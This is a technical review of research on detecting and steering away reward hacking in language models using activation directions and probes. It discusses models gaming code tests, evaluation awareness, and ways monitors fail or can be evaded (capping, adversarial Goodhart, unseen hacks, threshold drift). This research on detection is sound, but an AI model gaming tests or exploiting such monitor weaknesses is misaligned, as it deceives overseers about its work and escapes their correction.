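Meek and colleagues tested the reverse connection by checking whether the direction they had built from hacking in code affected lying in fiction. They asked Qwen3.5-27B to write short stories in which the main character would lose something by answering a question honestly. In one, a man's stereo stopped working a week after its warranty ended. He ships it to the manufacturer, which will replace it for free if he says it broke in transit.

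They steered the model along the hacking direction as it wrote stories, and a language model then judged whether each character had lied. The table shows the share of stories with a lie at the two strongest settings and without steering. Each cell in the first six rows covers 20 stories.

| Story | Steered away from hacking | No steering | Steered towards hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken stereo | 25% | 45% | 90% |
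| Loaf of bread taken back from a host | 10% | 35% | 70% |
| Scraped car | 20% | 15% | 40% |
| Missed scene in a daughter's play | 10% | 15% | 35% |
| Exaggerated résumé | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| Stained sweater as a gift | 5% | 20% | 20% |
| All six | 27% | 33% | 56% |

Steering the model towards hacking clearly increased lying overall, although the effect varied a lot between stories. Steering equally strongly away from hacking had little effect overall, but lying went up in the résumé story. This suggests that the increase from steering towards hacking wasn't simply a result of disrupting the model.

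A method for decoding directions into words also linked the direction to "disguised", "trick" and "cunning", and its opposite to the Chinese words for "confirm" and "correct". Hacking and dishonesty therefore seem to share part of their representation in this model.

But a character lying in a story is different from a model lying, because the reader knows that the story is fiction. The direction might represent trickery or selfishness in general. An overlap also doesn't guarantee that a direction built from lies would detect hacks, since the overlapping part could be small. Still, the result is a reason not to dismiss deception as a signal on the basis of Wu and Tang's experiments. Their models were much smaller, and the prompt didn't forbid overwriting the test function, so the models had less reason to hide doing so.

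### Finding and testing directions for evaluation awareness

Researchers usually build a direction for evaluation awareness from pairs of prompts that describe the same task, one as a test and the other as ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used 16 such pairs, matched in style, length and topic, and tested the direction on four separate datasets. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared a matched control prompt with one stating that the model was being tested.

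They then added this difference to the activations of Claude Opus 4.6, or subtracted it, during six evaluations. In every evaluation, their translation tool found more signs of awareness when they added it and fewer when they subtracted it. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the tool reads activations that the steering has already changed. On three safety tests, steering away from awareness also made the model say less often in its own text that it was being tested, which is a more independent check.

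Changing the prompt avoids the problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude rewrite test questions to look more realistic. For example, one chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. Measured evaluation awareness fell or stayed the same in all 11 evaluations, though some of the differences were small enough to be noise.

Two other projects tested steering on models with a known response to evaluation. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) reports that Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently under evaluation and found a direction whose removal suppressed that behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used a model that outputs a marker more often when the prompt describes an evaluation. Telling the model that the scenario was not an evaluation almost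 eliminated the marker, and steering with vectors worked less well than changing the prompt. A direction can therefore influence behaviour related to evaluation without capturing everything the model uses to recognise a test.

### Mistaking the format for the test

Test questions often differ from ordinary requests in having fixed layouts and multiple-choice options, and a probe can learn to recognise these features without detecting anything about evaluation. Devbunova checked this in Llama-3.1-8B by varying the format and the purpose of the prompt separately. The ordinary probe learned from benchmark questions and casual user requests, while the balanced probe learned from tests and requests that each included both benchmark and casual formats. The table shows how often each probe classified a prompt as an evaluation.

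| Prompt | Ordinary probe | Balanced probe |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark question | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Test question in conversational form | 0% | 100% |
| User request | 0% | 0% |
| User request rewritten as a benchmark question | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The ordinary probe had learned to recognise the format. It flagged almost every rewritten user request and missed every conversational test. Balancing the formats fixed both errors, but this doesn't prove that the new probe detects evaluation awareness. The test prompts and user requests came from different datasets, so the probe may have learned other differences between them. Both probes also classified every prompt from two safety benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, as ordinary use.

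The problem may be smaller in larger models. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) argues that these models rely less on format and more on context. To locate the signal, the paper measures how far each layer's AUC is from 0.5 in either direction, so 0.2 counts as much as 0.8. This is a sensible way to find where the information is, but anyone using the signal in a monitor also needs to know in advance whether a high score means more awareness or less.

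Rollouts of the same programming problem share a prompt, so format is unlikely to explain differences between them. But the text the model writes can still confound the comparison. If Wu and Tang's direction partly reflects the topic of testing, the fake test functions could account for some of the rise in Phi-4-mini's scores. Llama wrote similar hacks, though, and its scores stayed almost flat, so the wording can't explain the whole rise unless the two models respond to it differently.

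### When every attempt is graded

Students who cheat in an exam know that they are in an exam, but so do the students who don't cheat. The same may be true of a model during reinforcement learning, where a grader scores every rollout. A simple formula shows how this affects detection. Suppose the awareness score of rollout $i$ on problem $p$ is

$$s_{p,i} = a_p + b\,H_{p,i} + \varepsilon_{p,i}$$

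Here $a_p$ is the awareness that the problem produces in every rollout, and $H_{p,i}$ is 1 for a hack and 0 otherwise. The term $b$ is any extra awareness during a hack, and $\varepsilon_{p,i}$ is random variation.

Awareness of the grader could be necessary for some hacks and still be almost useless for detecting them. When a researcher compares rollouts of the same problem, $a_p$ cancels out. If $b$ is zero, the AUC is 0.5, even if the model is fully aware of the grader in every rollout. If $b$ is half the standard deviation of the random variation, and that variation is normally distributed, the AUC is only about 0.64.

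Llama's flat scores are expected under this explanation but don't prove it. A stronger test would vary the model's awareness while keeping the task and the loophole the same, and measure the hack rate. If hacking fell when researchers suppressed awareness, awareness would be contributing to it, even with an AUC near 0.5. If hacking rose, awareness would have been reducing it, and evaluations would underestimate how often the model hacks in ordinary use.

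### What a higher awareness score could tell an auditor

Before a model's release, an auditor could use evaluation-awareness scores to decide how far to trust a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their tool to check 50 random tokens in each transcript for awareness. They found it in 2 of 50 transcripts from ordinary coding sessions, both about designing evaluations. Awareness appeared in more than 5% of transcripts for 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned being tested. Results from such evaluations may not predict behaviour in ordinary use well.

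A higher evaluation-awareness score doesn't show that the model is hacking, because a model can recognise a benchmark and still solve it honestly. The tool also found awareness on standard science and programming benchmarks, sometimes naming the benchmark. A score of 20% doesn't mean that the model assigns a 20% probability to being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the scores only to compare evaluations or conditions.

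A low score alone doesn't rule out evaluation awareness either. On the blackmail test, the tool found awareness less often than the model openly expressed it, apparently because the 50 sampled tokens often included none from the relevant passage. The tool could just as easily miss a brief thought about a grader in a long coding session.

Checking whether the model represents what the grader rewards may be more useful for detecting reward hacking. In another experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a reward function that favoured even numbers. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then edited the tool's text to describe a penalty for even numbers, converted the change into a steering vector and applied it at one token of the system prompt. The model gave odd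 numbers more often with this vector than with a random one. However, the model's behaviour on this prompt was brittle, and graders in real training seldom state the reward openly, as this prompt did.

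## What a direction score measures

Wu and Tang call the shortcut direction "an effective representational proxy for detection". This could mean that the score predicts hacking, that the direction represents the concept of a shortcut, or that the model uses this representation when it hacks. One of these can be true without the others. For example, the score could predict hacking because the direction represents something else that often accompanies hacking, even if the model doesn't use that representation when it hacks.

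A developer who only wants to flag suspicious rollouts needs the score to predict hacking. The other two claims, that the direction represents shortcuts and that the model uses it when it hacks, matter when conditions change or somebody acts on the score. A direction that represents shortcuts is more likely to respond to a new kind of shortcut, and if the model uses the direction when it hacks, weakening it should reduce hacking. Wu and Tang's AUC of 0.97 is evidence that the score predicts hacking. Their suggestion that the models represent hacking as opportunism also requires that "shortcut" correctly describe the direction.

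### Controls for prediction

A probe powerful enough to learn almost anything can do well on new data without revealing much about the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this. They trained probes to read each word's part of speech, from 45 possible tags, using the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They also built a control task by giving every distinct word a random tag, so that "dog" might get tag 17 in every sentence. Because the tags are random, a probe can succeed at the control task only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

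| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, restricted to 10 dimensions | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

All three probes predicted parts of speech about equally well. But the neural network probe learned the random tags almost as well as the real ones, so its accuracy is weaker evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech.

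*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that these control tasks don't resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so a probe does best by memorising each word's tag. Selectivity is therefore a useful but narrow measure of how much a probe can memorise.

A concept direction can have high selectivity even if it only tracks a difference in wording. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, is therefore too generous a guide here when it takes high selectivity as a sign that the activations genuinely encode the property. Suppose we took Wu and Tang's pairs, randomly chose which sentence in each pair counts as the shortcut, and recomputed the direction. Over many random draws, it would classify about half of the 20 held-out pairs correctly, while the real direction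 classifies all 20. Selectivity, the difference between these two accuracies, would be about 50 points. It would be just as high for a direction that only distinguished "can" from "should", because that difference is also consistent across the published pairs. Memorisation isn't the main worry here, since Wu and Tang computed the direction without any rollouts.

A more useful control tests a specific alternative explanation for a probe's accuracy. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether transplanting an activation from a model's chain of thought would lead to the right answer. Transplants from early positions worked more often, so a probe could do fairly well by detecting position alone. The researchers trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations from the same position, so that these probes could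 use only position to predict the labels. The real probes' AUCs were higher by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B. The same control would suit hacking detectors, because the decision to hack tends to come late in the reasoning.

### From information to representation

Even with good controls, predicting hacking from a model's activations shows only that they contain information about it. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) draws on the philosophy of cognitive science to propose three criteria for activations to represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible for the activations to misrepresent the property. Harding treats these criteria as building blocks for a theory, not as a strict definition.

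Information is the easiest to test. Let $Z$ be the label of a rollout, hack or not, and $h$ its activation. The information that $h$ carries about $Z$ is

$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h)$$

where $H(Z)$ is the uncertainty about the label before reading the activation and $H(Z \mid h)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe's expected loss on new data (its cross-entropy) can't be lower than $H(Z \mid h)$, so a low loss guarantees some information. If half of the rollouts are hacks, $H(Z)$ is 1 bit. An expected loss of 0.2 bits would then show that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits about hacking. Activations that encoded only the success message printed by a fake test function could also pass this test.

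The misrepresentation criterion is more helpful for checking a name. Harding imagines that BERT, a language model from 2018, wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. One possible explanation is that BERT represents "waltzes" as a verb. This explanation holds only if BERT represents parts of speech and can misrepresent them.

A model can also mistake a shortcut for a correct solution. In an example from Beigi and colleagues, the task was to sort a list. At step 40 of training, the model submitted an object that counts as equal to anything, and its reasoning treated this as a correct solution. At step 140 it submitted the same kind of hack, but its reasoning stated that the object didn't sort anything and would pass the tests anyway.

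A direction that represents the model's own judgment of what is a shortcut should give a higher score at step 140, while one that responds to the text of the hack should score both about equally. The second kind could be better for catching hacks, because it wouldn't miss those the model mistakes for honest work. Wu and Tang grouped rollouts by what the code did, so their results don't distinguish between the two kinds.

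*Representation in large language models* (2025) has nearly the same condition for information and a related one for use, but argues that a test for representation doesn't need to include misrepresentation. The misrepresentation criterion is still useful for hacking detectors because it suggests looking at cases where the model's judgment and the facts differ.

### Whether "shortcut" is the right name

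In the three shortcut pairs that Wu and Tang print, the opportunistic sentences contain the phrases "maximize my score", "score well" and "get high scores". The honest sentences also mention some form of measurement, but they refer to its purpose and never to a score. They use "properly" once and "genuinely" twice.

The direction could therefore represent an intention to game a measure, an interest in scores, or a cynical tone. The other 77 pairs may be better balanced. But the controls for verbosity, formality and code style don't rule out any of these readings.

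A small example shows how two concepts can end up in one direction. Suppose that gaming a measure adds a vector $g = (2, 0)$ to the activation, and talking about scores adds $t = (0, 1)$. If every opportunistic sentence does both and every honest sentence does neither, the difference in means is

$$d = g + t = (2,\ 1)$$

A text about scores that involves no gaming then raises the direction score by 1. A text that involves gaming a measure raises the direction score by 4, or by 5 if the text is also about scores.

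To separate the two concepts, a researcher would write four versions of each sentence, gaming ($G$) and honest ($H$), each with and without talk of scores ($S$):

$$d_g = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(h_{G,S} - h_{H,S}) + (h_{G} - h_{H})\big]$$

The effect of talking about scores cancels within each bracket, which leaves $d_g = (2, 0)$. Devbunova's balanced probe used the same idea to separate tests from their format. The method assumes that the two effects add, which may be only roughly true in a real model.

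Other sets of sentences could test whether "shortcut" is the right name for the direction. One set could describe honest shortcuts, such as using a formula instead of adding a hundred numbers one by one. If these also score highly, "shortcut" is a good name in the everyday sense, but the direction will flag efficient code. Another set could describe a colleague who closes tickets without fixing them, to test whether the score depends on the sentences being in the first person. A third could describe careless work that nobody is measuring. If only the sentences about gaming a measure score highly, "gaming a metric" would be a better name.

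Beigi and colleagues did more to compare rival concepts. They built a direction for coding success, and it predicted their three components less well than the components' own directions did, especially for proxy recognition and exploit reasoning. They also checked whether the three components were a single property. The components overlap but aren't interchangeable, since the scores for proxy recognition and exploit reasoning had a correlation of 0.58, while those for correctness self-assessment and exploit reasoning had a correlation of only 0.28.

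### Deciding to hack and deciding not to

Some confounds come from the situation in which hacking happens, not from the wording of the examples. Meek and colleagues found one by comparing the segments in which a model hacks with those in which it declines to hack. Their hacking direction $u$ comes from subtracting the declining vector from the hacking vector, and the cosine similarity of 0.35 between these vectors is a larger overlap than it may sound. If $\hat{s}$ is the direction they share, scaled to length 1, then

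$$\hat{v}_h \approx 0.82\,\hat{s} + 0.57\,u \qquad \hat{v}_d \approx 0.82\,\hat{s} - 0.57\,u$$

The hacking vector $\hat{v}_h$ therefore lies closer to what hacking and declining have in common than to what separates them. A researcher who compared hacking only with the rest of the model's reasoning would get $\hat{v}_h$ as the detector. Its score would also rise when the model declined to hack, so it could easily flag a model for deciding to be honest. If the two shifts were equally large, the score would rise 35% as much when the model declined as when it hacked.

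Meek and colleagues suspected that the shared part marks an approaching decision, since both kinds of segment usually come shortly before a tool call. To test this, they built another direction from turns without any hacking or declining, comparing tokens 20 to 60 places before the end of the reasoning with tokens more than 200 places before it. They matched the two groups by how far into the turn the tokens came, so that the direction wouldn't just measure how long the model had been reasoning. On validation rollouts, the direction separated the groups with an AUC of 0.74, compared with 0.56 for a probe that used only position.

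This "approach to action" direction has a cosine similarity of 0.63 with the shared part, so an approaching action seems to explain much of the overlap between hacking and declining, but not all of it. When Meek and colleagues decoded the shared part into words, they got "anyway", "fake" and "workaround", among others. A model that declines a hack has usually thought of one, so the shared part may also reflect having a hack in mind.

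Subtracting the vectors removes the shared part from $u$, but $u$ still has a cosine similarity of −0.24 with the approach-to-action direction. In many of the declining segments, the model says it will submit its solution, which it does less often in the hacking segments. Steering away from hacking therefore also pushes the model slightly towards finishing. Even after the researchers removed this component, the direction still decoded to words such as "disguised" and "trick", so it doesn't just track whether the model is about to stop.

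### Removing a direction

Harding proposes testing whether a system uses some information by reducing that information in the activations, leaving everything else unchanged, and seeing whether performance suffers. It is hard both to reduce the information and to leave everything else unchanged. Wu and Tang suppressed the shortcut direction only during training, when the model could adapt to the change, so other studies provide clearer evidence.

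Beigi and colleagues removed the directions for all three of their components, each at one layer chosen in advance. The hack rate fell by 26 percentage points, more than when they removed random directions, directions computed from shuffled labels or the direction for coding success. Adding the three directions increased hacking. On coding tasks that didn't mention a grader, removing the three directions lowered accuracy only from 61% to 59%, while removing the coding-success direction lowered it to 44%. The drop in hacking therefore doesn't seem to result from general damage to the model.

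But removing the directions also suppressed partly honest solutions, which passed the training tests and some of the complete tests. More programs failed the training tests. The directions more plausibly help the model work out what the grader will accept, which matters for honest work too. If they were specific to cheating, removing them should have left partly honest solutions largely unaffected. Beigi and colleagues also take the result as evidence about behaviour that depends on the grader, and they don't recommend the method as a clean fix.

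Removing a single direction also poses a technical problem, because a new probe may still recover the same information. In *Refit the Probe*, Yuhang Jiang (2026) trained small networks on tasks such as tracking how deeply brackets are nested. He removed the direction that a probe had found, then trained a new probe on the altered activations. In 58 of 60 cases, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original's.

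The simplest explanation is that a network can store the same information more than once. Suppose the activation is $(y, y)$ and the probe reads the first number. Setting it to zero leaves $(0, y)$, and a new probe can read $y$ from the second number. Performance collapses if the later layers use the first number and stays the same if they use the second, although the activation still contains $y$ in both cases.

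Yuhang Jiang then removed one direction after another until a linear probe could no longer beat chance. Two pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their accuracy, compared with less than 3% when he removed the same number of random directions. These models are tiny by current standards, and bracket counting is far simpler than reward hacking, so the numbers may not carry over. But the same caution applies to the 26-point drop that Beigi and colleagues found. The drop shows that the model's behaviour is sensitive to these directions, but neither it nor the hacking that remained shows whether the model needs the three components to hack. Training a new probe after the removal would be an easy way to find out how much information was left.

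### Steering with directions that have other names

Meek and colleagues tested several ways of steering Qwen3.5-27B on 30 impossible tasks, with two attempts at each. The simplest was to add a negative multiple of the hacking direction $u$ to every reasoning token. A more selective method, capping, changes an activation only if its projection onto $u$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$:

$$h \leftarrow h - \max(0,\ u \cdot h - \tau)\,u$$

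For example, with a threshold of −8, a token's projection of −3 drops to −8, while a projection of −10 stays the same.

They also tried two vectors built in other ways. They optimised the first to make the model more likely to write sentences such as "I should not reward hack" and less likely to write its original hacking sentences. For the second, they put a specification (a set of written principles against gaming tests) in the prompt, then compared the model's activations when it cited these principles with its activations during the rest of its reasoning. The table shows some of the results, including the effect of the specification without steering. As a check on ability, the last column shows performance on the original, solvable versions of the same tasks.

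| Intervention | Hacked | Submitted honestly | Solved original task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 60% | 75% |
| Hacking direction, capped at −8 | 3% | 72% | 77% |
| Hacking direction, capped at −16 | 0% | 85% | 73% |
| Hacking direction, 4 subtracted | 2% | 88% | 70% |
| Optimised vector, 16 added | 0% | 92% | 82% |
| Specification vector, 8 added | 3% | 80% | 72% |
| Specification in the prompt | 2% | 78% | 77% |

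Steering along $u$ clearly reduced hacking, with little sign of lost ability. With only 60 attempts in each cell, the differences among the successful methods could easily be due to chance. The 90% confidence interval for an observed hack rate of 0% extends to 4%.

These results support the claim that $u$ influences hacking, but they do little to confirm that its label is correct. The optimised vector reduced hacking at least as well, although it decoded to digits and unrelated fragments. The specification vector decoded to words such as "compliance" and "refuse". A direction can therefore reduce hacking even if it has a different label or no meaning that researchers can recognise. The comparison also lacks a random vector of the same size, which would show how much the effect depends on the choice of direction.

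The written specification did about as well as steering, which weakens the practical case for changing activations. But most of its effect disappeared when the researchers added a sentence in which the task's owner told the model to disregard any rule that kept it from passing the tests. They didn't test steering with that sentence added.

Steering can also make a model worse at its tasks. *Steering Away From Shortcuts*, a thesis from the University of California, San Diego, subtracted a "cheating direction" from a coding model on 103 tasks from ImpossibleBench. The cheating rate fell from 7.8% to 1.0%, but the rate of legitimate solutions also fell, from 23.3% to 13.5%. The direction may also have represented something useful, such as persistence on hard problems.

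Steering only while the model read the prompt reduced cheating to 3.8%. The thesis suggests that the model mostly commits to cheating at that stage. But the model keeps using the prompt's activations as it writes, so the steering could have taken effect much later.

### A second proxy on top of the first

The reward $R$ is already a proxy for the real goal $G$. A direction score $S$ is a second proxy, meant to show where the first one goes wrong. A developer who subtracts it from the reward, with some weight $\alpha$, trains on $R - \alpha S$. If all the quantities are on the same scale, the remaining error is

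$$(R - \alpha S) - G = (R - G) - \alpha S$$

The subtraction helps only if $S$ is high where the reward overstates success. Even a perfect hacking detector would leave some error in the reward, because a program with an honest mistake can pass incomplete tests, and the detector should give that program a low score.

Goodhart's law can apply to the second proxy as well as the first. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people rely on it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen, and each could affect a direction score.

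Regressional Goodhart can arise from random error alone, because selecting for a high value of an imperfect measure also selects for errors that raise the value. Suppose a developer samples 16 rollouts and keeps the one with the lowest shortcut score. If real honesty and random error each contribute variation with a standard deviation of 1 to the scores, the chosen rollout will look about 2.5 units more honest than average, but only about 1.25 of those units will be real.

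In this example, selection still helps, but less than it seems to. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the outcome depends on how common very large errors are. If the distribution of errors has a long tail, selecting harder can make the true result worse. A few badly misjudged rollouts could therefore matter more for a direction score than a small average error, and AUC gives little information about them.

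Extremal Goodhart occurs when a relationship that holds in the normal range breaks down outside it. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of an instrument that underestimates wind speeds above its design limit. Strong steering can push activations well outside the range in which researchers tested a direction. On a set of tasks in ordinary language, Meek and colleagues cut hacking from 42% to 6% with a strong optimised vector. The share of honest and complete answers rose from 54% to 83%, a clear improvement overall, but the hack rate alone overstated the improvement because the share of broken answers also rose, from 4% to 11%.

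In causal Goodhart, someone changes the measure without making a matching change in the goal, like a teacher who raises grades by editing them. Capping does this to a direction score by preventing any token from scoring above the threshold at that layer. A monitor that reads the same direction there would then find nothing, even if the model still hacked. It would need to use a different direction or the model's output.

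A measure can also correlate with the goal because both have the same cause. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes answers that are both longer and better because they are more informative. Rewarding length then produces longer answers that aren't any better. Similarly, code comments that name the shortcut were common in HackTrace. If a direction responded to those comments, telling the model not to write comments would lower the score without reducing the cheating.

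In adversarial Goodhart, an agent responds to the measure for its own benefit, as the rat farmers in Hanoi did. If a low shortcut score increases the reward, a model benefits from hacks that score low. GRPO will reinforce any such hack that appears, even if the model has no information about the detector. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* describes deliberate manipulation as unlikely in its experiments because the models were too weak, and it warns that its results might not hold for stronger ones. That warning is relevant to models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, which hid exploits in METR's tests.

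## Where detectors fail on new hacks, tasks and models

Most published AUCs for hacking detectors come from tests on the same model, the same kind of task and the same few hacks that researchers used to build the detector. A developer who uses a detector will eventually encounter new models, tasks and hacks. Several groups have measured how much accuracy detectors lose on them.

### Hacks missing from the training data

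MultiMax is the HackTrace detector that averages the eight highest token scores. Jiang and colleagues retrained it after removing one kind of shortcut from the training examples, and also trained versions on only one of HackTrace's two set-ups. The table shows within-problem AUCs on unseen problems.

| Training data | Test tampering | Hard-coded answers | Special-casing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All kinds of shortcut | 0.968 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
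| No test tampering | 0.764 | 0.994 | 0.999 |
| No hard-coded answers | 0.967 | 0.992 | 0.999 |
| No special-casing | 0.972 | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| Read-only tests only | 0.818 | 0.991 | 1.000 |
| Editable tests only | 0.972 | 0.951 | 0.981 |

The detector recognised hard-coded answers and special-casing almost perfectly, even when the one being tested was left out of its training data. But both shortcuts build the visible test cases into the solution, so examples of one are a good substitute for examples of the other. Test tampering happens in a different file and has no similar hack in the training data, and the AUC for it fell to between 0.76 and 0.82. That range is probably a better guide to how the detector would do on a hack that nobody has thought of.

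Transfer worked better in the opposite direction. A detector trained only on rollouts with editable tests, where nearly all shortcuts are edits to the tests, did well on hard-coding and special-casing. This may be partly because HackTrace contains 176 hard-coded or special-cased rollouts with editable tests, some of which were probably in the training data.

Detectors transfer worse between hacks that have less in common. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on the activations of a reward model, which scores answers as a substitute for human judgment, rather than on those of the model being trained. The detectors transferred between sycophantic and needlessly long answers with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.77, but the AUC was only 0.55 to 0.62 when either the training or the test hacks involved gaming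 code tests. Hacking can spread even where detectors transfer poorly. A model trained to game code tests became 22.5% more sycophantic without any reward for sycophancy.

### The best detector changes with the setting

Jiang and colleagues chose MultiMax by cross-validation. They divided the training problems into three groups, then trained each detector on two groups and tested it on the third, using each group as the test once. This method can show which detector does best on new problems of the same kind, but not which will do best when the environment or the hacks change.

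To test that, they applied their detectors without retraining to MBPP, a collection of basic Python exercises. Here the model gets one turn and one visible test, and has no test file to edit. The table compares MultiMax with the detector that averages the token scores using learned weights.

| Test | MultiMax | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-validation on HackTrace | 0.986 | 0.975 |
| Trained with editable tests, tested with read-only tests | 0.959 | 0.671 |
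| Trained on HackTrace, tested on MBPP | 0.634 | 0.917 |

Neither detector is consistently more robust than the other, probably because the hacks in a training set share several features and a detector can get a high AUC by relying on any of them. Suppose every hack in the training data contains a comment admitting the shortcut and a copied test output. A detector that responds to the comments would do as well in cross-validation as one that responds to the copied outputs. If the hacks in a new environment had no comments, the comment detector's AUC would drop to 0.5 and the other detector's would be unaffected. Holding out whole environments during validation, instead of individual problems, would expose this difference, but it requires labelled hacks from several environments.

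Qwen3-8B didn't learn to hack the MBPP exercises, so the researchers ran solutions written by a smaller model, Qwen3.5-4B, through Qwen3-8B to obtain activations. The hacks and the honest solutions mostly came from different versions of the smaller model, so the detector's 0.917 could come partly from recognising which version wrote the code.

### Text that the monitored model didn't write

Hacks are rare, so researchers may train a detector on examples from other models, which they call off-policy text. The monitored model's activations are the same whether it reads a text or writes it, as long as it sees exactly the same tokens in the same order. But another model may hack in different ways or comment its code differently, so a detector trained on its hacks may have seen nothing like those of the monitored model. And if all the hacks come from one model and the honest examples from another,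 the detector can learn to tell which model wrote a text rather than whether it contains a hack.

Kirch and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation*. Jiang and colleagues cite such work as raising questions about how well probes generalise as an agent changes. Their MBPP test can't show how much off-policy text matters, because the environment and the author of the text both changed. The same doubt applies to a detector built by running public collections of hacks by Claude, Gemini and GPT models through an open model, so it would still need a test on hacks that the open model wrote itself.

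### When the threshold no longer fits

A detector can keep ranking hacks above honest work and still fail because its threshold is wrong. Meek and colleagues had to choose new thresholds when they applied steering vectors built from coding rollouts to 400 ordinary-language tasks from School of Reward Hacks, because the activations were distributed differently. They chose the thresholds using 91 of the tasks and tested on the other 309, where the vectors still reduced hacking.

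Capping changes only activations that score above a threshold, such as −8, so it needs a new threshold when scores shift on a new task. With the threshold at −8, capping would do nothing if the new scores were all around −12, and would change the activations at almost every token if they were around 0.

Meek and colleagues tested steering here, not detection, so the result shows that the direction still influences hacking, but not that its score would identify hacked answers. They used only one model, and they trained new versions of their optimised vectors with target sentences suited to the new tasks.

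Monitors need new thresholds for the same reason. For example, a detector might have an AUC of 0.97, scores for honest and hacking rollouts that follow bell curves of equal width, and a threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate. If every score on a new task is half a standard deviation higher, the AUC stays at 0.97 but the false-positive rate rises to 3.4%.

The differences in HackTrace were larger. Jiang and colleagues set MultiMax's threshold to flag 1% of honest rollouts in the main test set, then applied it to rollouts whose prompts no longer gave permission to cheat. It flagged 0.1% of the honest rollouts with read-only tests and 3.0% of those with editable tests. In each set-up, the honest scores had barely changed from the main test set, so the original 1% was probably an average of two different false-positive rates.

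Adjusting a detector's threshold to reset its false-positive rate on a new task is fairly easy, because it requires only honest rollouts from that task, which are usually plentiful. But measuring how many hacks the new threshold catches requires examples of hacks.

### Differences between models

A concept direction or trained probe is specific to the model it was fitted on. Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B both have 4,096 numbers in each activation, but the number at a given position means something different in each model. Researchers can reuse the method on another model, but they have to fit a new direction or probe.

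The method works fairly well on other models, though the best version of it may differ between them. When Jiang and colleagues repeated their study on Llama, the weighted average had an AUC of 0.939 and MultiMax 0.920, whereas MultiMax had done better on Qwen3-8B. They also collected and judged 8,960 new rollouts for the larger Qwen3-14B, and a MultiMax detector trained on that model's activations had an AUC of 1.00 on held-out data.

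Models also differ in when the signal appears. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* found that scores peaked early in Llama's reasoning and late in Qwen's. In Falcon, scores rose late when 5% or 10% of the fine-tuning examples were hacks and were more even when the share was higher. These patterns held for reasoning lengths from 64 to 512 tokens. A monitor that read only the first part of the reasoning could therefore work in Llama but miss much of the signal in Qwen.

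Among the versions trained entirely on hacking examples, the detector also agreed with GPT-4o more closely in Llama (F1 of 0.961) than in Qwen (0.784). The detector had learned to tell fine-tuned versions of a model apart, so the differences in timing may partly reflect how fine-tuning affects each family rather than when each one starts to hack.

### What a high score means in an agent

An agent chooses actions one at a time, and it can exploit a grader only if an available action allows it. In *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States*, Wilhelm and Kao (2026) applied the detector from the earlier study to agents in two environments. One was ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, to which they added actions such as choosing an easy grader and claiming that a task was complete. The other was WebShop, a simulated online shop.

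The table covers five versions of Qwen run in ALFWorld, each fine-tuned on data with a different share of hacking examples. It shows each version's average detector score and how often its actions were exploits.

| Hacking examples in fine-tuning | Average score | Actions that were exploits |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.495 | 0.3% |
| 5% | 0.816 | 0.7% |
| 10% | 0.283 | 4.9% |
| 50% | 0.894 | 45.0% |
| 100% | 0.966 | 1.9% |

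The highest-scoring version rarely exploited the game, while the lowest-scoring version exploited it more often than three of the others. The mismatch was worse in Falcon. The version trained on ordinary instructions had an average score of 0.075 and used exploits in 4.3% of its actions, while the version trained only on hacks scored 0.999 and never used an exploit.

Wilhelm and Kao interpret a high score as a lasting tendency that leads to hacking only in the right circumstances. That is possible, but all the versions played the same modified game, so a lack of opportunity doesn't obviously explain why the highest-scoring ones hacked so little. The scores may instead reflect traces of the fine-tuning data that have little to do with exploiting this game.

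The researchers then tried to predict each agent's next action. They compared predictions from the activation scores alone with predictions that also used the model's uncertainty about its next token and facts about the situation, such as the previous action and how far the agent had got. They reported the gain over guessing in the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average precision as the threshold is lowered to catch more cases.

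Adding context helped a lot in predicting poor play but did little for predicting reward hacking. For bad actions in general, which included invalid moves and steps backwards, the gain rose from 0.020 with activation scores alone to 0.164 with everything included. For exploits, the gain barely changed, from 0.109 to 0.111, and the AUC fell slightly, from 0.769 to 0.756. Adding uncertainty without the facts about the situation gave the largest gain for exploits, 0.131.

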